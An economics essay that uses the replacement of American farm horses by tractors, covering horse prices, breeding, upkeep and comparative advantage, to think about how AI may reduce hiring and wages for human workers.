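A gap in what machines can do may not protect a worker, even while it lasts. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a series of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand or pass it to an AI system and check the result. When the AI fails, the person has to ask and check again, so if each check takes four minutes and the AI gets the step right half the time, checking takes eight minutes on average. But if the AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one.

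Their example has three steps. The times below are in minutes, for ease of reading.

| Step | Doing it by hand | One check of the AI's work | AI success rate | Average checking time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm assigns each step separately, it should give the first two to the person and the third to the AI, which takes 35.4 minutes of human time in total. If the AI does all three, it gets the whole series right only about 26 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so the person needs 3.9 attempts on average. But each attempt takes only four minutes of the person's time, for the check at the end, so the total is 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore does best by giving the AI the second step as well, even though the AI fails at it seven times in ten and a person could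 do it in about half the time it takes to check the AI's work. Keeping the person on that step would break the chain of AI steps and bring back the time-consuming work on the first.

Demirer and colleagues describe this as overturning comparative advantage. More precisely, it overturns the practice of applying comparative advantage one step at a time. Ricardo's reasoning still holds when whole chains of steps are compared. Even so, workers can no longer count on being hired for a particular step because they are better at it. On the corn farm, the same principle had the opposite result. The tractor was better at ploughing, but horses did it because they were already there for the next step.

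Some evidence suggests that firms already behave this way. Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people use AI with the order of steps in documented business processes and in occupations. Steps done by AI came in unbroken runs far more often than chance would produce, and AI was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring ones. These findings are correlations. A language model supplied the order of steps for the occupations, but the pattern also appeared in the business processes, where practitioners had written down the order.

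The model's weakest assumption is that checking the final output reveals mistakes made in intermediate steps. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, one architecture project required a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic images of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, malformed 3D model and a good-looking picture from an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. When faults can be missed this way, a firm still has to pay someone to inspect the intermediate steps.

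## How falling horse prices slowed the tractor and ended breeding

Horses that lost part of their work to tractors could still compete on price. After adjusting for inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, according to Olmstead and Rhode. Tractor prices also fell steeply over those years, but horse prices fell almost as much, and feed got cheaper too.

The fall in horse prices is the most direct evidence available on whether being cheap protects a worker from being replaced by a machine. Low prices probably helped keep many grown horses at work. But they also made raising new ones unprofitable, so the working horses grew old and few young ones replaced them.

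USDA's *Agricultural Statistics 1936* (1936) gives the average value of a horse and of a mule on American farms each January. The table rounds these values to the nearest dollar and does not adjust them for inflation.

| January | Horse | Mule |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | $108 | $120 |
| 1915 | $103 | $112 |
| 1920 | $96 | $148 |
| 1922 | $71 | $89 |
| 1925 | $64 | $83 |
| 1930 | $70 | $84 |
| 1932 | $53 | $61 |
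| 1936 | $97 | $120 |

The average horse lost 38 percent of its dollar value between 1915 and 1925, and more in real terms because most other prices had risen. *The Horse Situation*, an April 1926 bulletin for farmers from Minnesota Farm Management Service Notes, measured horse prices by what the money would buy. By that measure, horses fell from a sixty-year high in 1911 to a sixty-year low in 1925. Mules held their value longer, then lost 44 percent of it between 1920 and 1925.

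These values are approximate because USDA's local correspondents estimated them. In January 1925 USDA complained that horse prices had become hard to collect because market values had dropped so far, and that the grades quoted had also changed.

Horses had to get cheaper quickly to compete with tractors. In January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of a Fordson from $625 to $395, which reduced it from the price of nearly nine average farm horses to that of five or six. During the Great Depression the advantage shifted to horses. Tractor makers barely changed their prices between 1929 and 1933 while most other prices were falling, so tractors became more expensive in real terms just as horses reached their lowest value.

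The average value of a horse then recovered, rising by 81 percent between 1932 and 1936, although farmers were still giving up horses. Farm prices in general were rising again, and after more than a decade of little breeding there were fewer young horses to buy.

### How a horse's price absorbed the tractor's advantage

A factory can make fewer tractors when prices fall, but horses that are already alive remain part of the supply. Olmstead and Rhode describe the horse as a durable capital good with an inelastic short-run supply: the number of grown horses can't change much from one year to the next, whatever the price. Owners who want to sell have to accept what buyers will pay, which depends on what the horse's work will be worth over the rest of its life, minus the cost of its upkeep.

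Suppose a horse has eight working years left. Its work is worth $100 a year, and its feed and care cost $80, which leaves its owner $20 a year. Ignoring interest and the value of its meat, a farmer would pay up to $160 for it. If cheaper tractors then reduce the value of its work by 10 percent, to $90 a year, the owner is left with only $10 a year, and the horse's price halves to $80.

A farmer who buys the horse for $80 pays $90 a year, $10 for the animal and $80 for its upkeep. The work now costs the same by tractor, so the buyer has no reason to prefer one, and the horse keeps working. The previous owner has lost $80.

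Cheaper feed also helped to keep horses competitive, and tractors were partly responsible for it. American farmers used the crops from 93 million acres to feed horses and mules in 1915, and from 65 million acres in 1930. They could grow crops for sale on the land this freed, which Olmstead and Rhode think almost certainly pushed down crop prices, including the price of feed. If upkeep in the example falls from $80 to $75, the horse's value rises from $80 back to $120.

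This explains why many studies found little difference between the cost of farming with horses and with tractors, a result that left readers wondering why farmers switched. The studies used the current prices of horses and feed, which had already fallen in response to tractors. In the example, a researcher who compared the two methods after the price fell would find no difference, even though the tractor had just become 10 percent cheaper to use. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that such comparisons mostly show that the market for horses was working properly. The small cost difference was a temporary stage in the replacement of horses and didn't mean that they would last.

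In this example, a lower horse price can save the farmer at most $20 a year, because he still has to pay for the horse's upkeep. Leontief saw that upkeep limits cuts to rations and wages in the same way.

### Displaced northern horses made the South's animals cheaper

Southern farmers bought most of their work animals from other regions. The 1920 census figures in USDA's 1925 bulletin show 296,138 mules in Alabama but only 4,533 mule colts under a year old, about 15 per thousand mules. Missouri, the centre of the trade, had about 176 per thousand. Dealers shipped animals from Missouri and neighbouring states across the country, and prices in every region tended to rise and fall together. So tractors that replaced teams in Illinois helped lower the price of teams in Alabama.

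In 1925 only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor, yet horse prices there had already fallen by half in five years. Prices fell just as manufacturers were introducing the first tractors that could cultivate cotton. Olmstead and Rhode also found records showing that California dealers for Caterpillar, a tractor maker, sent the horses they took in part-exchange to the southern market because they wanted fewer horses for sale near their own customers.

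Tractors were only one reason for the fall in southern prices. Crop prices also collapsed in the farm slump after 1920, which would have made work animals less valuable even without the tractor. The South was slow to adopt tractors partly because farms were small, wages were low, and cotton growers who replaced their workers with a tractor in spring risked having nobody to pick the crop in autumn. Olmstead and Rhode add cheap animals to these reasons but do not estimate how much of the delay they caused.

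### How much the low prices mattered

One attempt to measure how much falling horse prices slowed the spread of tractors found almost no effect. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2013) built a model of American farming in which farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year. Given actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model closely reproduced the spread of tractors from 1910 to 1960. When they reran it with horse prices held at their 1910 level, tractors spread at almost the same speed, because the price of the animal was a small part of the cost of farming with horses.

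Wages mattered much more. Farming with horses took a lot of human labour, and real farm wages doubled between 1940 and 1950 after halving in the early 1930s. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model had about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. Better tractors also mattered a great deal. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated that the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, and without that improvement their model fell far short of the real number of tractors.

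This result weakens the claim that cheap horses held back the tractor, but does not refute it. The experiment fixed only the price of the animals. Feed was a separate cost in the model, so we learn little about the effect of cheaper feed. The model also treats the country as a whole, while the case for a delay is strongest in the South. And it assumes that farmers can easily rent every input, which leaves out a farmer who already owns four horses and can't get a decent price for them. On balance, falling horse prices probably slowed the tractor, most of all in the South, but nobody has shown that the delay was long.

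The low price of horses also could not make up for their slowness. Olmstead and Rhode borrow this point from the Russian economist A. V. Chayanov, who studied peasant farms where extra workers were hard to hire. Suppose a team of horses can plough 60 acres in the season at $1.50 an acre, while a tractor can plough 150 acres at $1.80. Each ploughed acre earns $5 before the cost of ploughing. The horses leave the farmer with $210 and the tractor leaves $480, provided the farmer can get the extra land. Even if the horses cost nothing, they would leave only $300. The farmer could use a second team, but it would need a second driver.

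### Why breeding stopped first

A horse was ready for work about four years after a farmer decided to breed it, so breeders had to guess well in advance what it would be worth. According to the USDA, producers received an average of $127.40 for a horse in 1917 and $76.30 in 1921. A farmer who bred a mare based on the 1917 price would have had a horse ready for work in 1921, when the average price was 40 percent lower.

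Olmstead and Rhode measured the incentive to breed horses with the price-to-rearing-cost ratio, the market price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising one. This is a version of what economists call "Tobin's q", the price of an asset divided by the cost of producing another. They were tempted to call theirs "Dobbin's q", after a traditional name for a farm horse.

Suppose it costs $100 to raise a colt to working age. If grown horses sell for $130, the ratio of price to cost is 1.3 and the breeder makes $30. If they sell for $70, the ratio is 0.7 and the breeder loses $30, so anyone who needs a horse is better off buying one than raising one. For a grown horse, the $100 is already spent, so its owner gains by keeping it at work as long as that work, after upkeep, is worth more than the horse would sell for. At $70, then, existing horses can keep working while nobody has a reason to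 raise replacements.

To test whether farmers behaved this way, Olmstead and Rhode needed a yearly estimate of what it cost to raise a horse. They started with a 1912 government survey that asked farmers across the country what it cost to raise a horse to age three. They extended the results to other years in two ways. One used differences between regions to estimate how the cost depended on input prices, and the other applied fixed weights to the prices of grain, hay, labour, land and credit. They then compared the ratio of horse prices to rearing costs with the breeding rate, which is the number of colts under a year old divided by the total number of horses and mules.

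The ratio and the breeding rate fell sharply together until the early 1920s, recovered a little in the mid-1930s, and fell again after the late 1930s. Two series that trend downward can look related by accident, so Olmstead and Rhode compared their year-to-year changes from 1914 to 1960. They allowed each change in the ratio to affect breeding in the same year and in the next three. A lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the breeding rate by 6.8 percent using one cost estimate and 9.2 percent using the other. About a third of that response, or slightly less, came in the first year.

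If the same relationship held for larger changes, halving the ratio would have reduced the breeding rate by roughly 40 to 45 percent. The regression can't distinguish breeders reacting to that year's price from those who had seen a tractor and expected prices to fall further. In both cases, the lower value of a grown horse discouraged people from raising another. Breeders had also responded to prices before tractors existed, cutting back markedly when horse prices fell in the mid-1890s.

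The supply of colts also depended on relatively few people. In 1920, 73 percent of farms had horses but only 1.5 percent had a stallion, and most farmers paid a stallion's owner to breed their mares. Many states required these owners to register their animals. In six important states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years earlier. Registration was cheap in most of these states, so Olmstead and Rhode infer that many owners had stopped breeding their animals.

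### A workforce without recruits

The effect on the number of working horses was small at first. Minnesota Farm Management Service Notes reported that between 1920 and 1925 the number of American horses and mules under two years old fell by 51 percent, from 3.3 million to 1.6 million. The number aged two and over fell by only 5.6 percent. According to the bulletin, Minnesota probably had more horses than it needed.

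The bulletin also warned that breeding could fall too far. If horses live for fifteen years on average, farmers need about 67 new colts a year for every thousand animals to keep the number steady, and they had been raising fewer than that for years. In Minnesota, 45 percent of horses were ten or older and only 10 percent were under four. The bulletin advised farmers that it was probably time to breed more good young mares, to maintain the supply rather than expand it.

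By 1931, according to USDA's yearbook, the country needed about 1 million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts a year to maintain its numbers, and breeders were producing half that number. This shortfall alone nearly explains how fast the number of horses and mules fell. If the animals live fifteen years, about 6.7 percent die each year. If colts replace only half of them, the total shrinks by about 3.3 percent a year, close to the actual loss of just under 3 percent in the 1920s and 1930s. The calculation is rough, since an older herd dies faster. But it suggests that the decline came mostly from farmers not replacing animals that died, and did not require them to get rid of many healthy working horses.

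The average age of horses and mules therefore rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. It dipped when the large group born in the late 1910s died and the price recovery of the 1930s brought some breeding back, then rose again after 1943. The return to breeding made sense for farmers who timed it well. A farmer who decided to breed in early 1932, when the average horse was worth $53, could have had a working horse in 1936, when the average was $97.

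The shift to tractors is visible much earlier in farmers' investment than in the number of animals. From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new pulling power that farmers added each year, except in the worst of the Depression in 1932 and 1933. Yet in 1930, when farmers had largely chosen tractors, most of the country's horses were still working and supplied most of the pulling power on farms. The two estimates measure tractor power somewhat differently, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

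In Csorba's figures, the number of horses and mules slaughtered each year in federally inspected plants was always less than half the fall in the number on farms. It was equal to 6 percent of the fall in 1940 and peaked at 48.6 percent in 1956. Most of the meat became dog and cat food.

Even these percentages are too high as a measure of how most horses ended their lives, because the yearly fall is a net figure. The number on farms fell by 314,000 in 1940, but more than that must have died or left, since new colts made up for some of the deaths. On the other hand, some horses may have gone to plants without federal inspectors.

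Slaughter did not rise steadily, either. According to USDA, inspected plants killed 136,000 horses in the year to June 1930 but only 19,000 in the year to June 1935. One likely reason is that live horses had become more valuable, while a horse's salvage value, what it fetches when nobody wants it for work, came mainly from its meat. Farmers' fondness for their animals probably also mattered, and Olmstead and Rhode think farmers' reluctance to sell old horses for meat slowed the change.

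### Hiring is an investment too

Much of this history does not apply to people. A horse could fall in price and still eat as much as before, but free workers are not bought or sold, so their wages have to fall instead. Parents also don't raise children to sell them at a profit, so no ratio of price to rearing cost determines how many people are born.

Employers make a similar calculation when they hire beginners. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 recruiting and training a junior analyst, who then earns the firm $20,000 a year more than their salary. The firm needs three years to recover this. If it expects AI to take over the job in two, it expects to lose $20,000 on each new analyst it hires. But it has already paid to train its existing analysts, and each still earns it $20,000 a year, so it keeps them. The number of analysts then falls as people retire or move on, without layoffs.

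A beginner in this example could save the job by accepting $10,000 a year less. Cheap labour can therefore help, as it did for horses, but the shorter the job is expected to last, the larger the pay cut must be. If the firm expects only one useful year, the beginner would have to give up $40,000.

People also pay for much of their own training. A student who spends years qualifying for a profession is betting on future pay, much as a breeder in 1917 bet on future horse prices, and students may stop making that bet before employers stop hiring. The consequences are very different, because a farmer who decided not to breed a colt had one fewer animal to feed, while a graduate whom nobody hires still needs to eat.

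Displaced workers can also affect other labour markets, as northern horses did in the South. If people who would have taken office jobs look for other work instead, they may push down wages in the occupations they enter and give employers there less reason to automate. AI would then spread more slowly in those occupations because the people in them earned less.

There are some signs that the trouble starts with hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published a report called *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown's (2026) account of the report in *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about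 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people "not being hired in the first place" rather than to layoffs.

AI is only a possible cause. The researchers point out that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual employment and the level projected from earlier years, so it depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

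Their evidence on beginners is more specific, though the effect is small. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. This difference is consistent with AI discouraging firms from training beginners. But the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, and if that boom was largest in the industries that now use AI most, some of the difference would have appeared even without AI.

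An analysis by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, reported in the trade publication Learning News, fits the same explanation. American employers have cut hiring for junior white-collar jobs more than for middle and senior ones. Junior employees cost more to train and are riskier to hire, so a firm worried about the future has reason to hire fewer of them, with or without AI.

Economists at the Canadian bank RBC are more sceptical, arguing in *Frozen job ladder* that it is too early to attribute a lasting change in employment to AI, because productivity is growing more slowly than when computers and the internet spread, when it grew by more than 3 percent a year. This is a good objection to the claim that AI is already doing the missing workers' jobs, but a weaker one to the claim that firms have stopped hiring because they expect AI to do those jobs later, since firms could do that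 before productivity rises. Horse breeders similarly cut back while horses were still doing most of the work on American farms.

If interest rates and the pandemic boom are the main causes, firms should start hiring beginners again if rates come down and as the effects of the boom fade. If they don't, AI becomes a more likely reason.

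## Why a cheap horse still cost too much to keep

Farmers who had stopped breeding horses still had to decide each year whether to keep the ones they owned. That depended on whether a horse's work over the coming year would be worth more than its upkeep, regardless of what the horse had cost to buy or raise.

A horse is worth keeping for work only if the yearly value of that work after paying the driver (R) is at least as large as the horse's yearly upkeep cost (U). The work can't be worth more to the farmer than it adds to his harvest, or more than it would cost him to get the job done another way. Once a tractor could do the job, the second limit was usually the lower one.

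The same rule sets the horse's price. A buyer gains R minus U in each of the horse's remaining years, plus its salvage value at the end, and will pay up to what those sums are worth today. The price can't fall below salvage value because the owner can always sell the horse for meat.

The horse from the earlier example has eight working years left and costs $80 a year to keep. This time, the calculation includes interest at 6 percent and assumes the meat is worth $15.

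| Yearly value of work (R) | Left after upkeep | Most a buyer would pay | Best use of the horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $134 | Work |
| $90 | $10 | $72 | Work |
| $82 | $2 | $22 | Work |
| $80 | $0 | $15 | Meat |
| $70 | –$10 | $15 | Meat |

As the value of the horse's work falls from $100 to $82 a year, its price drops by more than four-fifths, and the horse is still worth working. Below $80.90, a lower price can't keep it in work, because the work no longer covers the $80 upkeep plus the 90 cents a year in interest the owner could earn by selling the horse for meat. If the work is worth only $70, even a neighbour who gets the horse as a gift loses $10 a year by working it.

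### What a year's keep cost

The best itemised budget comes from *Cost of Work Horses on California Farms* (Adams, 1926), which reports what 187 farms spent on 812 work horses in 1922. Few of the farmers kept books, so most of the figures are their own estimates, which trained investigators went through item by item.

| Yearly cost per horse | Dairy and field-crop farms | Orchards and vineyards |
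|---|---|---|
| Feed | $89.80 | $118.61 |
| Chores, such as feeding and grooming | $22.52 | $43.55 |
| Shelter | $11.27 | $17.25 |
| Harness and other equipment | $7.11 | $5.35 |
| Shoeing, medicine and taxes | $6.47 | $7.08 |
| Interest, depreciation and deaths | $26.41 | $19.30 |
| Total | $163.58 | $211.14 |

The average horse on the dairy and field-crop farms was worth $112. Apart from a little tax, the only yearly costs that depended on this price were interest, depreciation and losses from deaths. A farmer who got the horse for free would therefore still have spent about $137 a year keeping it, more than the horse was worth. If the feed had also been free, he would have spent $47 a year, nearly half of it on the labour of looking after the horse.

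These figures also give a rough estimate of how far the value of a horse's work could fall before it no longer covered upkeep. If farmers were paying a sensible price for horses, they expected a horse's work to cover its upkeep of $137 plus the $26 annual cost of owning it. The work was then worth about $164 a year, or 19 percent more than upkeep, so a fall of only 16 percent would have eliminated the margin.

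Feed was a larger share of the cost in the Midwest. *The Horse and the Tractor* (Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein, 1921) put feed at 72 percent of the cost of keeping a horse on farms in western Illinois between 1913 and 1918. The share rose to almost 79 percent in 1917, when wartime feed prices were high.

Growing the feed for horses took a great deal of land. A grown farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year, according to Olmstead and Rhode. Between 1880 and 1920, farm horses and mules consumed the output of roughly 22 percent of the country's harvested cropland, and animals in cities and mines consumed another 5 percent. Around 1910, the farm animals also used about 80 million acres of pasture. The cropland needed for feed fell from a peak of 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960.

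Horses also took up people's time. USDA estimated that Americans spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules in 1944 and 109 million in 1960. The 1944 total works out at about 63 hours per animal, compared with about 60 around 1920, so a quarter-century of progress in farming had not made horses quicker to look after. By 1960 the figure had fallen to about 35 hours per animal, probably because so many of the remaining animals hardly worked.

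By 1944, farmers were spending 760 million fewer hours a year on animal care than around 1920, and 1.1 billion fewer on growing feed. Together these savings were almost twice the 940 million hours that tractors saved in the fields, so comparing how fast a horse and a tractor can plough leaves out most of the labour saved.

### What comparative advantage was worth to a horse

Suppose that in a day a horse can either plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles, where a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile. A tractor can either plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor gives up 10 ton-miles for each acre it ploughs, but the horse gives up only 5, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

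A farmer with one horse and one tractor has three acres to plough today, and can hire out any spare time for hauling. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor ploughs the other two and has time to haul 30 ton-miles. Without the horse, the tractor has to plough all three and can haul only 20. Comparative advantage therefore makes the horse's day worth 10 ton-miles of hauling, twice what the horse could have hauled itself.

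Whether a horse's comparative advantage makes it worth keeping depends on prices. Say the horse costs $150 a year to keep and works 150 days, hauling 10 ton-miles a day. Each working day has to earn $1 to cover the horse's keep. If hauling pays 15 cents a ton-mile, the day is worth $1.50 and the farmer gains 50 cents. If hauling pays 8 cents, the day is worth 80 cents and the farmer loses 20 cents, even though the horse's comparative advantage is the same.

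So far the farmer has had only one tractor, which is why its time was so valuable. At 15 cents a ton-mile, a tractor earns $7.50 a day from hauling. If it costs $4 a day to own and run, again leaving out the driver, farmers will buy more tractors. The extra hauling will push the rate down to 8 cents, where a tractor earns only what it costs. At that rate, a horse earns less than it costs to keep.

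A horse ploughs as much in a day as a tractor does in one-fifth of a day. If farmers can get as many tractors as they like for $4 a day, nobody will pay more than 80 cents for a horse's day, however much ploughing there is to do. If manufacturers bring the cost of a tractor down to $2 a day, that limit falls to 40 cents.

The textbook argument for comparative advantage is usually about trade between two countries, each with a fixed number of workers. Farmers, however, could buy more tractors and save on feed by getting rid of their horses. The argument is more reassuring if something limits the number of machines, and some economists expect a lasting shortage of compute to limit AI in this way.

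### What farm accounts showed

Some farm studies found that tractors were far cheaper than animals. Csorba cites 1943 research from the coastal plain of North Carolina, where using a tractor instead of mules cut operating expenses per acre by up to 50 percent, but only for certain operations. A farmer who still needed mules for the others would have saved less on the farm as a whole.

Accounts from South Dakota showed the opposite. *Tractor and Horse Power in the Wheat Area of South Dakota* (Hampson and Christophersen, 1932) compared farms in one county in 1930. Power cost about $1.20 per acre of crops on farms that used only horses, and $1.60 on farms with a small tractor and two horses. In cash, nine horses cost their owner $24 a year because he grew their feed himself, while a small tractor cost $281, mostly for fuel and oil.

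Their comparison did not count the time spent looking after horses. Adding that time, at 60 hours per animal and the common local wage of about 25 cents an hour, would bring the cost to roughly $1.58 an acre on the horse farms and $1.68 on the tractor farms, which removes three-quarters of the difference. The comparison also left out the drivers' wages, and horses needed more hours of driving. On one farm that Hampson and Christophersen examined closely, field work for grain and flax took 1,640 hours with horses. They calculated that a tractor would have cut this to 730.

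Two men worked that farm, and neither could find work elsewhere to fill any time a tractor saved. Hampson and Christophersen calculated the effect of selling eight of the farmer's horses and buying a tractor, first with nothing else changed, and then with the farmer using the spare time and feed to farm 200 more acres of rented land and keep four more cows. The table gives the yearly income from wheat, cattle and butterfat, after the cost of power and a few other expenses.

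| Price of wheat per bushel | Keep the horses | Tractor, same farm | Tractor, larger farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | $720 | $310 | $1,109 |
| 45 cents | $467 | $57 | $512 |
| 30 cents | $294 | –$116 | $35 |

Cattle and butterfat prices fall along with wheat in the lower rows. At 1930 prices, a tractor was a very good purchase for a farmer who had a use for the time it saved, and a bad one otherwise. At the lowest prices, horses were the best choice either way, because fuel cost as much as before while everything the farm sold had become cheap.

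The cost of keeping a horse therefore depended on what else the farmer could do with his time and his land. In the early 1930s many farmers had few other uses for either, which helps explain why the switch to tractors slowed.

### Why cheaper feed did not save the horse

Tractors had also made feed cheaper, and feed was the largest part of a horse's upkeep. The South Dakota accounts suggest that this helped horses a good deal while crop prices were low, so it is puzzling that it wasn't enough to keep them in use.

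Horses remained expensive to keep partly because the other costs did not fall as feed prices did. If feed had halved in price, a horse on the Californian dairy and field-crop farms would have cost only 27 percent less to keep. The estimates of care time show no reduction either, and cheaper oats did not lower the price of a stable or a set of harness.

Feed prices could also fall only so far, because other animals could eat the feed. Olmstead and Rhode note that the pasture that horses no longer needed went mostly to dairy cows and beef cattle. On the South Dakota farm, the feed from eight horses would have supported the four extra cows and their young, which would have brought in $384 a year at 1930 prices and $216 even at the lowest prices in the table. A farmer who fed his own hay to a horse didn't have to buy it, but he gave up the milk and beef it could have produced.

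Rising wages probably mattered more. A team and a tractor each needed one driver, but the tractor covered more ground. In South Dakota, a man with five horses could plough 6 acres in a ten-hour day. With a small tractor he could plough 11.5 acres, at a cost of $8.16 plus his wage, commonly $2.50.

At that wage, ploughing 6 acres by tractor cost $5.56. If a farmer would pay the same to have five horses do it, and $2.50 went to their driver, each horse's work was worth 61 cents. If the wage doubled to $5, the tractor's cost would rise to $6.87, but $5 of that would go to the horses' driver. Each horse's work would then be worth only 37 cents, almost 40 percent less, even though the horses pulled as well as before.

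Cheaper feed could in principle offset the higher wage. A horse that worked 93 days a year, about the average in Illinois, would lose $22 a year from the wage increase. South Dakota farmers fed a horse for about $34 a year, so feed would have had to become two-thirds cheaper. It would have had to fall further to cover the chores, which would also cost twice as much. Real farm wages did double in the 1940s, when the number of horses and mules fell faster than in the 1930s.

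Horses also had to be fed even when there was no work for them. Handschin and colleagues found that Illinois farm horses worked an average of 928 hours a year, or about three hours a day, because farmers had to keep enough of them for the busiest weeks. In the dry year of 1914, farmers had fewer weeds to kill and smaller crops to bring in, so the average fell to 819 hours. An hour of horse work cost 12.5 cents that year, up from 9.7 cents the year before.

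Adams calculated that a Californian horse cost 23 cents an hour if it worked 750 hours a year and less than 8 cents if it worked 2,250. He described the savings from an idle horse as "at best small". Farmers could save more by turning idle horses out to pasture, though this also took land. The all-horse farms in South Dakota kept their horses on pasture for an average of 155 days a year.

An idle tractor also cost money. Of the $497 a year that a small tractor cost in South Dakota, $225 was for interest, depreciation and taxes, which the owner had to pay whether or not he used it. The rest, more than half, he paid only if he ran the tractor. In *Horses, tractors and farm equipment*, Hopkins found that many farmers on the larger Iowa farms he studied used a tractor to get through the busy season and kept fewer horses for the rest of the year.

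No one seems to have measured how much each of these explanations contributed across the country, but Olmstead and Rhode's statistical work gives some idea. Between 1920 and 1960, the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to farm wages accounted for about 22 percent of the increase in their measure of tractor ownership. Larger farms accounted for another 8 percent. Most of the rest was a general trend over time, which covers improvements in tractors and farmers learning about them.

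The most likely explanation is that cheap feed lowered the cost of keeping a horse, but the value of the horse's work fell further. Tractors improved and spread to more jobs, and each hour a person spent driving or looking after horses became more expensive.

### Will human upkeep fall as fast as human wages?

Falling living costs are also the best reason to doubt that human workers would decline as working horses did. Feed was the only part of a horse's upkeep that tractors made much cheaper. Advanced AI could lower the cost of nearly everything a person needs, including food, medicine, electricity and house building. If wages fell by 90 percent and the cost of living fell by 95 percent, workers would be better off.

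Some things people need, such as land, are hard to make more of. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and can live on $20, with $15 going to goods that machines can produce and $5 to the use of land. Then suppose the cost of using machines falls to a tenth of what it was, both for making those goods and for doing the worker's job.

| | Wage | Machine-made goods | Land | Total upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
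| At first | $100 | $15 | $5 | $20 |
| Machines ten times cheaper | $10 | $1.50 | $5 | $6.50 |
| Machines a hundred times cheaper | $1 | $0.15 | $5 | $5.15 |

At first the worker earns five times the cost of upkeep, and land is a minor expense. After the second improvement the worker can't afford even the land, although everything else is almost free.

Rents might change. They would rise if data centres and power stations needed the same land, much as dairy farmers had a use for the horses' pasture. They would fall if cheaper construction and transport let people live comfortably in places where few want to live now. The machines would need some land and energy too, so their own costs might stop falling well before they were a hundred times cheaper. The outcome depends on how much scarce land and energy a person needs for a day's work compared with a machine doing the same work.

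But some other parts of upkeep, such as nursing and childcare, cost less when wages fall, as long as people still provide them. Minimum housing standards can keep the cost of living up even when people could live more cheaply.

Like horses, people need to eat when idle, but their employer usually doesn't pay for it. Handschin and colleagues explained that a farmer could lay off a hired man, "thereby stopping expense, when there is no work to be done." The man still had to eat, so his pay while he worked had to cover the time when he didn't. If AI left people with only a few hours of work a week, an hourly wage that looks comfortable today might not be enough to live on.

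The free horse example also casts doubt on the positive-price claim. Besides wages, employers may have to pay for a desk, equipment, insurance, a supervisor and someone to correct mistakes. If these cost more than the person's work is worth, the employer loses money even when the person works for nothing. Some work, such as writing a poem at home, needs very little of this, so people could probably still sell a few hours of labour for something, though that is far less than a job.

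For now, wages in rich countries are far above subsistence. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) cites an estimate that a British building labourer earned 16 times the subsistence level in 1820 and 167 times in 2000. A Californian horse in 1922 did work worth about 1.2 times its upkeep. That margin could hardly have stayed much larger for long, because breeders would have raised more horses.

The figure of 167 assumes a very low standard of subsistence. By that standard, a labourer who earned £100 a day could survive on 60 pence, which would not rent a room anywhere in Britain. In practice, low-paid workers in expensive cities earn little more than their living costs, and some already earn no more than that.

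Even taken at face value, the margin would mainly delay the point at which falling wages reached the cost of bare subsistence. That would take about 49 years if wages fell by 10 percent a year relative to that cost, and a little more than seven years if they halved every year.

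## Where working animals survived, and why

About 200 million working animals still pulled ploughs and carts or carried loads in 2026, according to *Count every one* (2026), a report by the animal-welfare charity Working Animals International. The United States had 6.65 million horses in 2023, about twice the number of horses and mules on its farms in 1960. A defender of the cheap-labour argument could fairly ask whether people kept these animals because they were cheap.

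Some working animals survived, mostly on small farms where people were poor. Others survived because machines could not reach the area or had no fuel, or because a community's rules kept machines out. Most American horses today survive because people like riding them, watching them race and having them around, and pay a good deal for it.

### Mules on small southern farms

The number of horses and mules in the south-eastern states, from Delaware down to Florida and across to Mississippi, fell from 4.4 million in 1920 to about 1.3 million in 1958, a loss of 71 percent. The region's share of the national total more than doubled over the same period, but only because the rest of the country lost its animals faster.

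Mules suited small cotton farms partly because a farmer could buy them one at a time. Miller, in *Book Review*, reprints a chapter by the historian George Ellenberg that describes a 1918 USDA study of farms around Belton, South Carolina. Farms with 11 acres per mule earned $238 for each animal. Earnings peaked at $422 per mule with 20 to 23 acres each, then fell to $386 at 28 acres or more. A farmer with 22 acres could keep one mule fully occupied, but a farmer with 30 acres had too much land for one mule and too little for two.

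No tractor was small enough to suit the smallest farms. A small tractor in South Dakota cost $225 a year even when idle, which comes to 75 cents an acre on a 300-acre farm but more than $10 an acre on a 22-acre one. Federal limits on how much cotton or tobacco a farm could plant kept many plots small, and Csorba noted that farmers with small allotments usually couldn't afford a tractor and its implements unless they also did paid work for others.

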